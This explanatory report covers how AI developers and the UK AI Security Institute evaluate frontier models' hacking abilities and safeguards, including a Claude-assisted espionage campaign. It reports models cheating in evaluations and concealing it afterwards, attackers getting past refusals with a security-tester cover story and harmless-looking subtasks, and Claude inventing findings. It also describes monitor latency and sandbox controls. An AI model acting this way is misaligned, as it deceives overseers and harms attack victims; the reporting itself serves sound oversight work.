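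Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 new ones, which Google took as confirmation that it was below the CCL. Google's discussion of the results doesn't give the score needed to reach either threshold. Its Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12, and Google had already counted two of those models as past an alert threshold, so the score needed for that threshold was probably no higher than six at that time. On two of the 11 challenges Gemini 3 Pro solved, it had found a shortcut that the designers did not intend. Experts read the records of those attempts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges without the shortcuts, and left the score unchanged.

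### Evidence that a model lacks an ability

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In 2024 AISI published a template for making this "inability" argument about hacking.

Failure on easy tasks is the best evidence that a model has not reached a threshold. A model that cannot exploit a well-known flaw on an unprotected machine will not be able to break into a bank's systems, provided that the harder job depends on the skill tested by the easier one and that the testers gave the model a proper chance. More failed attempts make the evidence stronger. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. With 200 failures in a row, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

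Passing an easy test proves much less than failing one. A model that captures a flag may have had a planted flaw to find, precise instructions, and nobody trying to stop it. After that success, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability because it fails easy tasks, but the result doesn't show that the model could attack a defended company. The developer must then either set a harder test or treat the model as if it had the ability.

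Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 end-to-end challenges in Google's harder test, which is good evidence that it could not automate whole attacks. But the critical capability level (CCL) concerns uplift, the help a model gives to human attackers. A model may fail a five-step attack because it cannot do one of the steps, which a human attacker could do instead. It can still give uplift through the separate tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of those. The end-to-end score alone therefore could not show whether the model had reached the CCL. Google also had other evidence, including outside testers' finding that the model was weaker on hard tasks than on easy ones.

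### Scores that are too low or too high

A model looks less capable than it is when testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do. OpenAI's framework requires testing with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run commands and keep track of its work). Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

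A model's score depends heavily on how much computing it is allowed to use during a test, which testers measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. A low score on a small budget may therefore underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who spends more.

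Testers may also evaluate an outdated version of a model. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer one, which completed a cyber range that the early version had never finished. Google's outside testers also worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, although Google checked the final version and found no material change.

Scores can also be inflated because solutions to many public CTF exercises are online, and a model trained on them may be reproducing an answer rather than working it out. New challenges avoid this problem as long as their solutions stay private.

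Models can also cheat during a test. Every model analysed in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes broke the rules of a hacking task, for instance by searching the web for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI regards its counts as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. In one test that AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve honestly, a model ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. When asked afterwards, models often did not report what they had done, so AISI's staff read the records of the runs by hand before publishing a score. This is slow, and the institute is under pressure to finish before a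 model's release date.

When models solve nearly all of a benchmark, testers can no longer use it to tell a good model from a better one. Google has retired its other cyber tests because they added little to the key skills benchmark, and only one of that benchmark's 12 hard challenges remains unsolved. Some newer tests leave more room for improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware but solved none in the top category.

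A model might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### How fast models are improving

AISI has tested models from several developers on the same tasks for years, which makes its results easier to compare than the companies' own. It sorts tasks by the experience a human would need. Models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience, for the first time. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks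 end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of expert-level tasks by April 2026.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can do. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the longest task it can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

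A safety buffer has to allow for this growth. If a developer fully assesses its models every six months, the length of the tasks they can do will grow by a factor of 1.7 between assessments at the slower rate, and 2.4 at the faster rate. A company that had based its buffer on the November estimate would have found it too small three months later.

The exact figures are uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, used expert estimates for the others, and had only six tasks that take eight hours or more. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' results show similar rates. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that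 worked with ten security professionals, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. These studies used different tasks and people, but they share a method and so could share its faults.

Even when AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a length. AISI could say that both models were well above the trend, but not by how much.

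### From planted flaws to a hardened network

For models this capable, AISI depends more on its ranges.

| Range | Simulated target | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system; 7 steps | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
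| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. Many models complete only part of such a range. The average number of steps they complete is a rough guide to their ability, but it can mislead because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. In a joint British and American test described in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The gap in ability was probably larger than the 11.5-step difference.

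Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, was meant to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute did not deliberately build a route to success into the network. The network had many of the protections that a careful company would use, such as encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models had no passwords and no hints about how to achieve their one goal, which was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research department's part of the network.

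AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and a model solved it on its first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 2.5-million-token limit in AISI's task-length tests would have stopped such a run about 3% of the way through, and the testers would have recorded a failure.

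The result still falls short of a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. The range had automatic defences but no security team, and a real team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

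Zero Energy comes close to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that concerns novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal, but the router error makes it poor evidence that the models could carry out such an attack from end to end. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would let it measure separately how well a model gets in and what it can do once inside.

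## What developers said in 2025 about nearing the thresholds

No leading developer announced in 2025 that one of its models had crossed a cyber threshold. Several said their models were getting close, and readers often read more into these statements than the developers had said. A developer may say that a model is below the threshold, that it has reached an early-warning mark, that the company will act as though its models could reach the threshold, or that the company cannot rule out that a model already has. These statements sound similar but require very different actions from the developer.

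### What each statement commits a developer to

| Statement | Example from 2025 | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | OpenAI on GPT-5 and hacking, August | No extra safeguards; new tests for the next model |
| The model has reached an early-warning mark | Google on Gemini 3 Pro and hacking, November | A closer assessment, and perhaps some safeguards |
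| We will act as though our models could reach the threshold | OpenAI on its coming models and hacking, December | Only what the company chooses to promise |
| We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold | Google on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and weapons | Safeguards suited to a model that has reached it |

A rating below the threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it. When OpenAI published o3's hacking scores in April 2025, it warned that they were probably lower bounds on the model's ability. According to OpenAI, a High rating for hacking requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before release, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A rating below High saves the developer this work.

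In December, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating" as though its models could reach High. That promise still allowed it to release a model as below High, without the safeguards that High requires, and it did so with its next model eight days later.

A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold has to act as if it had. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. OpenAI first made such a statement about hacking in 2026. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

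These statements are easy to confuse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, the head of a security firm, responded to the December warning by saying that "models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits" had already lowered the barrier for criminals. OpenAI had used nearly those words to define High, a level it said none of its models had reached.

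### OpenAI's ratings from o3 to GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Its hacking ratings did not change during 2025, although the underlying scores changed a great deal.

| Model | Date in 2025 | Capture-the-flag exercises | Simulated networks solved without help | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 59% of professional-level exercises, on an older and easier set | 0 of 2 | Below High |
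| ChatGPT agent | July | About level with o3, on a harder set | 0 of 2 | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August | 27% | 0 of 5 | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 76% | 6 of 8, and one in part | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 | December | Strong, but short of OpenAI's mark for High | 7 of 11 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December | OpenAI's best result so far | 8 of 11 | Below High |

The apparent fall from 59% to 27% between April and August was largely due to a change in the test. In July, OpenAI replaced its exercises with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, and warned against comparing the new scores with old ones. GPT-5 scored only slightly lower than o3 on the new set. The 27% and 76% probably both refer to professional-level exercises, since those are the only ones OpenAI reported for Codex-Max.

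One of the simulated networks, that of a fictional online retailer, gives a better picture of the year because OpenAI kept using it. The model starts with access to one machine and has to find an administrator's password on a badly protected server, use it to take over the online shop, and steal data from the company's cloud storage. In April, o3 failed even with a rough attack plan, and succeeded only when the testers gave it part of the code. In August, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, was the first model to succeed with just the plan. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could succeed without help.

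GPT-5 showed some ingenuity in tests by an outside firm, Pattern Labs (now Irregular). In one test, it had to steal a file from another computer on a network. After a direct attack failed, GPT-5 read the activity logs on an open file server and worked out that the target computer regularly sent files to prove its identity. It forged a security certificate with a key that someone had left on the server, redirected the target's traffic to its own machine, and asked for the secret file instead of the usual one. But GPT-5 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

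### The jump from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce long logs that quickly fill it. With compaction, the model can carry its work over into a new context window and continue, for millions of tokens if necessary. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in its tests. Much of hacking is trying one possible way in after another, so a model that can work longer without losing track will solve more exercises even if it knows no more about security.

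Irregular's results for the same model fit this explanation. Its testers did not make full use of compaction, and they found Codex-Max no better than GPT-5, and possibly slightly worse. Codex-Max solved 26 of their 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29. Probably both results are right and the model's persistence had improved far more than its skill, though OpenAI's headline figure could also have exaggerated the progress. Greater persistence would still help an attacker.

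In August, gpt-5-thinking-mini beat the larger gpt-5-thinking on the simulated networks, and OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model usually stopped working sooner. Pattern Labs allowed GPT-5 only 50 turns per challenge in its August tests. In December, Irregular allowed GPT-5.2 1,000 turns, and according to OpenAI the model succeeded on average in 83% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws (up from 35% for GPT-5), 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks (up from 49%) and 73% of attempts at evading detection (up from 51%). Some of that rise must come from the extra turns, so it overstates how much the models themselves improved in four months, and the August tests probably understated what GPT-5 could do.

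XBOW, which sells an automated system that breaks into clients' software to test its security, argued as much at the time. About a week after GPT-5's launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that putting GPT-5 into this system had raised its pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%, and that the system broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. XBOW had a product to promote, and it compared GPT-5 with the Anthropic and Google models it had used before, not with o3. The result supports OpenAI's own caveat about lower bounds, though it does not show that GPT-5 had reached High. An attacker with good engineers could have built a similar system.

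### Why OpenAI kept its models below High

To explain the ratings, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack towards a goal, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each skill with a test. A model had to excel at all three tests to be rated High, but that alone was not enough, because none of the tests included a well-defended network that someone was monitoring.

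By December, the rating depended heavily on consistency. OpenAI measured it with CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real web-application flaws that OpenAI's own experts consider fairly straightforward. Each run counts separately, so the model gets no credit for succeeding on a later try. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) called this strong but insufficient, arguing that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with large-scale hacking.

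Consistency does matter for some attacks. If an intrusion has ten steps and the model gets each one right 87% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 25% of the time, and a failed step may set off an alarm. That makes the model a poor tool for breaking into one particular bank. But an attacker who tries it on 1,000 companies would still get into about 250 of them, and OpenAI's High threshold is largely about attacks at scale. The framework's wording for High also doesn't mention consistency. OpenAI added that condition when it interpreted the threshold, and the strictness of the condition may have decided the rating.

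The system cards contain another hint that GPT-5.2-Codex was close to the High threshold. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote that the capture-the-flag score fell short of its mark for potentially High capability. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it wrote only that the score was the company's best so far. OpenAI may have dropped a stock sentence, or the model may have passed the mark, in which case the rating was based on the other tests and the company's judgement.

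GPT-5.2-Codex also did worse than its predecessor on the simulated networks, solving 8 of 11 where Codex-Max had solved 9. This difference means very little, because OpenAI counts a network as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 tries. A model that succeeds in 5% of its tries would fail such a test 44% of the time, so two equally good models can easily differ by one or two networks. With so few networks, scoring rules matter too. In November, Codex-Max got only partial credit for completing one scenario by a route the designers had not intended, while in December GPT-5.2-Codex got a full pass for doing much the same on a repaired version of that scenario.

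OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is responsible for applying the threshold, advised against rating Codex-Max High, but recommended harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, and more care to ensure that outside testers get the most out of each model. It also suggested that OpenAI consider whether a model could cause severe harm by some path other than the two in the framework.

### The warning of 10 December

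In its public warning in December, OpenAI repeated its forecast from the Codex-Max system card three weeks earlier that its models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". It cited the jump from 27% to 76%, and said that it expected the trend to continue and would plan and test accordingly. It also predicted that people might be able to misuse any leading developer's models for hacking, not just its own.

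Much of the post described OpenAI's plans. The company would train models to refuse clear abuse, monitor its products for malicious use, and hire outside experts to attack its defences from end to end. It would also offer vetted defenders stronger capabilities, establish a Frontier Risk Council of security specialists, and provide Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, free to some open-source projects. The post did not set dates for most of these measures or specify which had to be ready before OpenAI released a High model.

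OpenAI also did not say when it expected that model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted this and quoted OpenAI's Fouad Matin as saying that the main driver was the models' ability to work for extended periods. Matin added that defenders would catch attacks relying on such persistence "pretty easily" in any defended environment. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating, since a model that defenders catch easily is not much use against hardened targets. It also shows that OpenAI was warning about models it expected to build, not claiming that existing ones could already defeat good security.

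### Google's early warning

Google formally reported nearing a threshold before OpenAI did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for hacking, but Google concluded that neither had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). In November, it reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro, although that model scored much higher on the hard challenges.

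Some of that improvement came from changes to the tests. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro longer runs than earlier models and extra tools, such as a custom web search, and cautions that the results are not strictly comparable. These changes are reasonable for a company that wants to know how dangerous its newest model is, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how fast the models are approaching the CCL.

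By November, Google's models had been above the alert threshold but below the CCL for months, while their scores on the old test had nearly doubled. Google could no longer tell from the alert alone whether a model had just reached the threshold or was almost at the CCL. It could also use its newer end-to-end challenges to tell the difference, at least until models began to solve some of them.

Because of the alert, Google also added precautionary safeguards against cyber misuse when it released Gemini 3 Pro, and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. But alert thresholds can change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not, under a revised framework that Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Comparing alerts across years therefore requires checking whether a difference comes from the model or from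 a new definition of the threshold.

### Anthropic's tests without a rating

Anthropic also tested its models' hacking ability, but it had no cyber threshold, so it could not say that a model was below one or might have crossed it. Customers and outsiders therefore did not get the one-line verdict that OpenAI and Google gave, although a verdict of "below High" on six models in a row was not very informative either.

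In November, Anthropic said it had previously argued that cybersecurity was at an inflection point because models had become useful for both attack and defence. It added that its own evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Anthropic did not give a unit for this doubling, but the pace is similar to AISI's estimate that month for the length of hacking tasks. A claim about the general trend does not oblige a developer to add safeguards to any particular model.

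### The espionage campaign

Anthropic made that claim while reporting a cyber espionage operation that it had detected in mid-September. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

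The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, most of which looked harmless on their own, and passed them to several copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing a client's defences. After a human chose the target, Claude mapped its network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved through the network, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

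Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, mainly to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission. If each attack took four hours of Claude's work and ten minutes of review, one person could in principle supervise 24 at once.

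Claude often exaggerated what it had found, and sometimes invented things. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic mentions no zero-days. The new element was how the group combined these tools and gave them to a model to use.

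### What outside experts disputed

Many security researchers doubted that the operation was as automated as Anthropic said. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe the attackers had got models to do things nobody else could. Other researchers said that AI agents still could not complete long attacks without human help, and that hacking tools had automated much of this work for decades. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was.

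Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are digital traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations can search for in their own systems. This is the best of the objections, because indicators would have helped possible victims and let other companies confirm parts of the story. Without them, readers must trust Anthropic's reading of records that only Anthropic has. An error in its first announcement made that harder. The announcement said Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

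Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic, according to The Stack, of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing such models. A motive for publishing a story is weak evidence that it is false. Anthropic's report was also embarrassing for the company, because it showed that attackers had posed as security testers to get its model to attack government agencies.

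The 80–90% figure is the weakest part of the account, because it depends on how Anthropic counts work. A model that scans 500 machines while a person makes one difficult decision has done most of the work by number of actions, but perhaps much less by importance. Tentler's doubts are easier to answer. Ordinary researchers often find that models refuse or fail, but this group used a cover story to get round refusals, could run many copies at once, and apparently accepted a high failure rate. It got into only a handful of its 30 or so targets.

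### Whether the campaign fits a threshold

No cyber threshold applied to Claude, but other developers' definitions provide a rough measure. The campaign falls short of Meta's lowest level because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It also falls short of Amazon's threshold, since there is no sign that Claude found new, high-value flaws. It probably falls short of Google's too, because a few stolen databases are very far from severe harm.

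OpenAI's definitions of High come closest to describing the campaign. Large technology companies and government agencies are presumably reasonably hardened targets, though Anthropic does not describe how the victims protected themselves. If Claude really did the work of a team of experienced hackers, it removed the kind of bottleneck the framework describes. The campaign also seems to fit OpenAI's looser December description, except perhaps for stealth, which is doubtful because the attack made several requests a second.

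OpenAI published the December description four weeks after Anthropic's report, and in the same month rated two of its own models below the level it described. The differences between Claude and OpenAI's models may explain this, although Anthropic expected that the espionage case reflected how attackers were using leading models in general. More likely, OpenAI's tests measured something different from what the case showed. They mostly recorded what a model could do alone, and Irregular's verdict on Codex-Max concerned the help the model would give to a moderately skilled attacker. The skilled, well-funded espionage group could check Claude's claims for errors and take over where the model got stuck, so it could benefit from a model that would have failed an unaided test.

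A model can therefore be useful in serious attacks while its developer correctly reports that it is below the threshold. This is partly deliberate, because the frameworks reserve their thresholds for disasters. It is also partly because tests mainly measure what models can do alone, whereas the first attackers to benefit were experts who used them as part of a team.

### Useful notice, publicity, or too late

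OpenAI's December warning about cyber capabilities proved accurate, which is the best argument that it was useful. The company later treated the successor to GPT-5.2-Codex as High for hacking, as readers of the post could have expected. It had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025, and the next month it treated ChatGPT agent as High in that field.

The warning was also good publicity for OpenAI, which gave the story to Axios first and used the post to promote Aardvark and a programme for customers who work in cyberdefence. Publicity was probably not its only motive, since it could have drawn more attention by rating Codex-Max High. Security specialists were wary of the tone. In SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, Allan Liska of the threat intelligence company Recorded Future cautioned against overhyping the danger. He said organisations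 that followed good security practice could still cope with the AI-assisted attacks his company had seen, though this might change. His point does not really conflict with OpenAI's, because he was describing current attacks and OpenAI was predicting future models.

The complaint that the warnings came late is stronger. By the time of OpenAI's post, Google's models had been above the alert threshold for months, and XBOW had shown in August that GPT-5 could do far more in a good system than OpenAI's tests suggested. The espionage group was active by mid-September, and Anthropic published its account two months later. Some delay was reasonable, since Anthropic needed time to investigate and notify the victims. Still, skilled attackers were using these models before any developer told the general public to expect a dangerous level of capability soon.

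The warning was also too vague to act on with much precision. It gave no date, so a hospital could not tell whether it had three weeks or a year to replace its old servers. Abbott's advice to get the basics of security right was sound, but it would have been just as sound without the warning. Defenders with early access to the models could make the most use of advance notice, but OpenAI's trusted access programme for them was still a pilot when the company released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December.

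## Which safeguards the thresholds require

A model with dangerous hacking skills can lead to severe harm in three ways. A malicious user can get it to attack someone, the model can attack someone without being told to, or a thief can copy its weights and run it without the developer's protections. A developer has to address each separately, because securing the weights does not stop a customer from using the model for crime, and a model that refuses every criminal request may still break out of a badly built test environment.

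### Stopping malicious users

Developers start by training the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, for instance by explaining how a type of attack works without writing the code for it. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase particular knowledge after training, which is called unlearning.

Because jailbreaks can defeat refusals, developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies for signs of abuse. When a classifier flags possible abuse, OpenAI may block the reply, pass the request to a less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, which can involve human reviewers. OpenAI has also added "activation classifiers", which inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. In principle, these could catch a harmful task described in innocent words.

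Developers can often learn little about a user from a single request. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 split its attacks into small technical jobs, most of which looked harmless. Developers therefore watch accounts over time, ban abusers, and try to stop them from returning under new names. For its Astra model, OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors can now consider more information when checking those users.

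Monitoring can work even after the model has helped an attacker, as long as the developer steps in before the harm becomes too large. This is realistic for an intrusion that takes hundreds of requests over several days, but much less so if the attacker needs only one working zero-day exploit, because they would still have it after being banned.

OpenAI's framework requires it to identify every plausible known way in which users could cause severe harm, and to show that at least one of three things blocks each of them: the model won't help, monitors will catch the user in time, or only trustworthy people have access. The company records this in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any limitations of the evidence. The framework accepts a single good defence against each way of causing harm, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that for hacking it could not rely on any single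 category of safeguard.

### Keeping a misaligned model under control

The most direct protection against a misaligned model is to limit what it can reach. Developers run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its code from affecting other machines. They can also cut its internet connection and give it only the passwords it needs for its task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI places each sandbox on a virtual machine, which separates the work from the underlying computer, and disconnects the whole cluster of computers from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

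A model at OpenAI's Critical level may be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected software, including the sandbox that contains it, so OpenAI also monitors what its models do. Since August 2026, OpenAI has used activation classifiers that run on every fragment of text a model produces and send anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

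An hour is much shorter than the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to get through AISI's hardened test network, but it is long enough to copy a password file. The monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks, which gives developers a reason to leave some activities unmonitored. Before August, OpenAI monitored only the uses it considered riskiest.

In OpenAI's products, the monitor can stop a task automatically. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, may then have to review the action before the model continues.

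OpenAI also trains models to respect security restrictions and stay within their assigned task. Its framework allows several arguments that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm: that it cannot act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that overseers will stop it in time, or that it lacks the access it would need. The argument that it cannot act alone will rarely work for hacking, because one way to reach the High threshold is to automate whole attacks.

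### Protecting the weights

OpenAI's security requirements for High models are mostly good corporate security, applied strictly. Staff can access only what their jobs require, must log in with more than a password, and need approval from several people to change critical systems. A team watches for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly.

Google DeepMind uses a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, to set how strong an attacker the security around its model weights should withstand. For a model that reaches its cyber threshold, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that looks for disloyal staff, and exercises in which testers imitate state-backed hackers.

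Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but it recommends no higher level, partly because it expects better defences to limit the damage after a theft. That argument is less convincing because a government that stole such a model could use it immediately, while many hospitals and small firms would take months to improve their security. Google DeepMind does recommend stronger security, at levels 3 and 4, for models that automate AI research.

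### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

When a model is rated High for hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards at different stages because the risks arise at different stages. Security controls apply during development, since a model can be stolen as soon as it exists. Safeguards against misuse must be ready by external release, when outside criminals could first use the model. Safeguards against misalignment must be ready before large-scale use inside the company, where thousands of copies might be working on the company's own systems. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

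OpenAI does not define "large-scale", and testing may not count as deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that takes effect only with large-scale internal use would not clearly have required safeguards against misalignment during that test.

OpenAI is also vague about how good the safeguards must be. It requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this wording "super vague" because it would suit any level of danger. The criticism is fair. The framework has a long appendix of possible safeguards, but OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and does not say how many jailbreaks would be too many. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, though OpenAI's leadership can decide without it.

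The rule for Critical sounds much stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Under this clause alone, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had written the standards. But another part of the framework requires OpenAI to also have safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

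The clause does not specify whether the halt covers only the dangerous model or also its successors, and it has no exception for work that would make the model safer. OpenAI probably intended the clause as a stopgap, since the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. When the threshold became relevant in 2026, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and continued other work under stricter controls.

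Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower, though the framework explicitly allowed work that improved safety. To guard against critical risk, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

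The old rule set a clear limit, though not a very low one, on the risk that could remain. Under OpenAI's (2023) definitions for hacking, a medium-risk model could more than double the productivity of skilled attackers on important tasks. The critical level included finding and building working zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which the 2025 version narrowed to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the critical level easier to reach, while the limit on the remaining risk became less clear.

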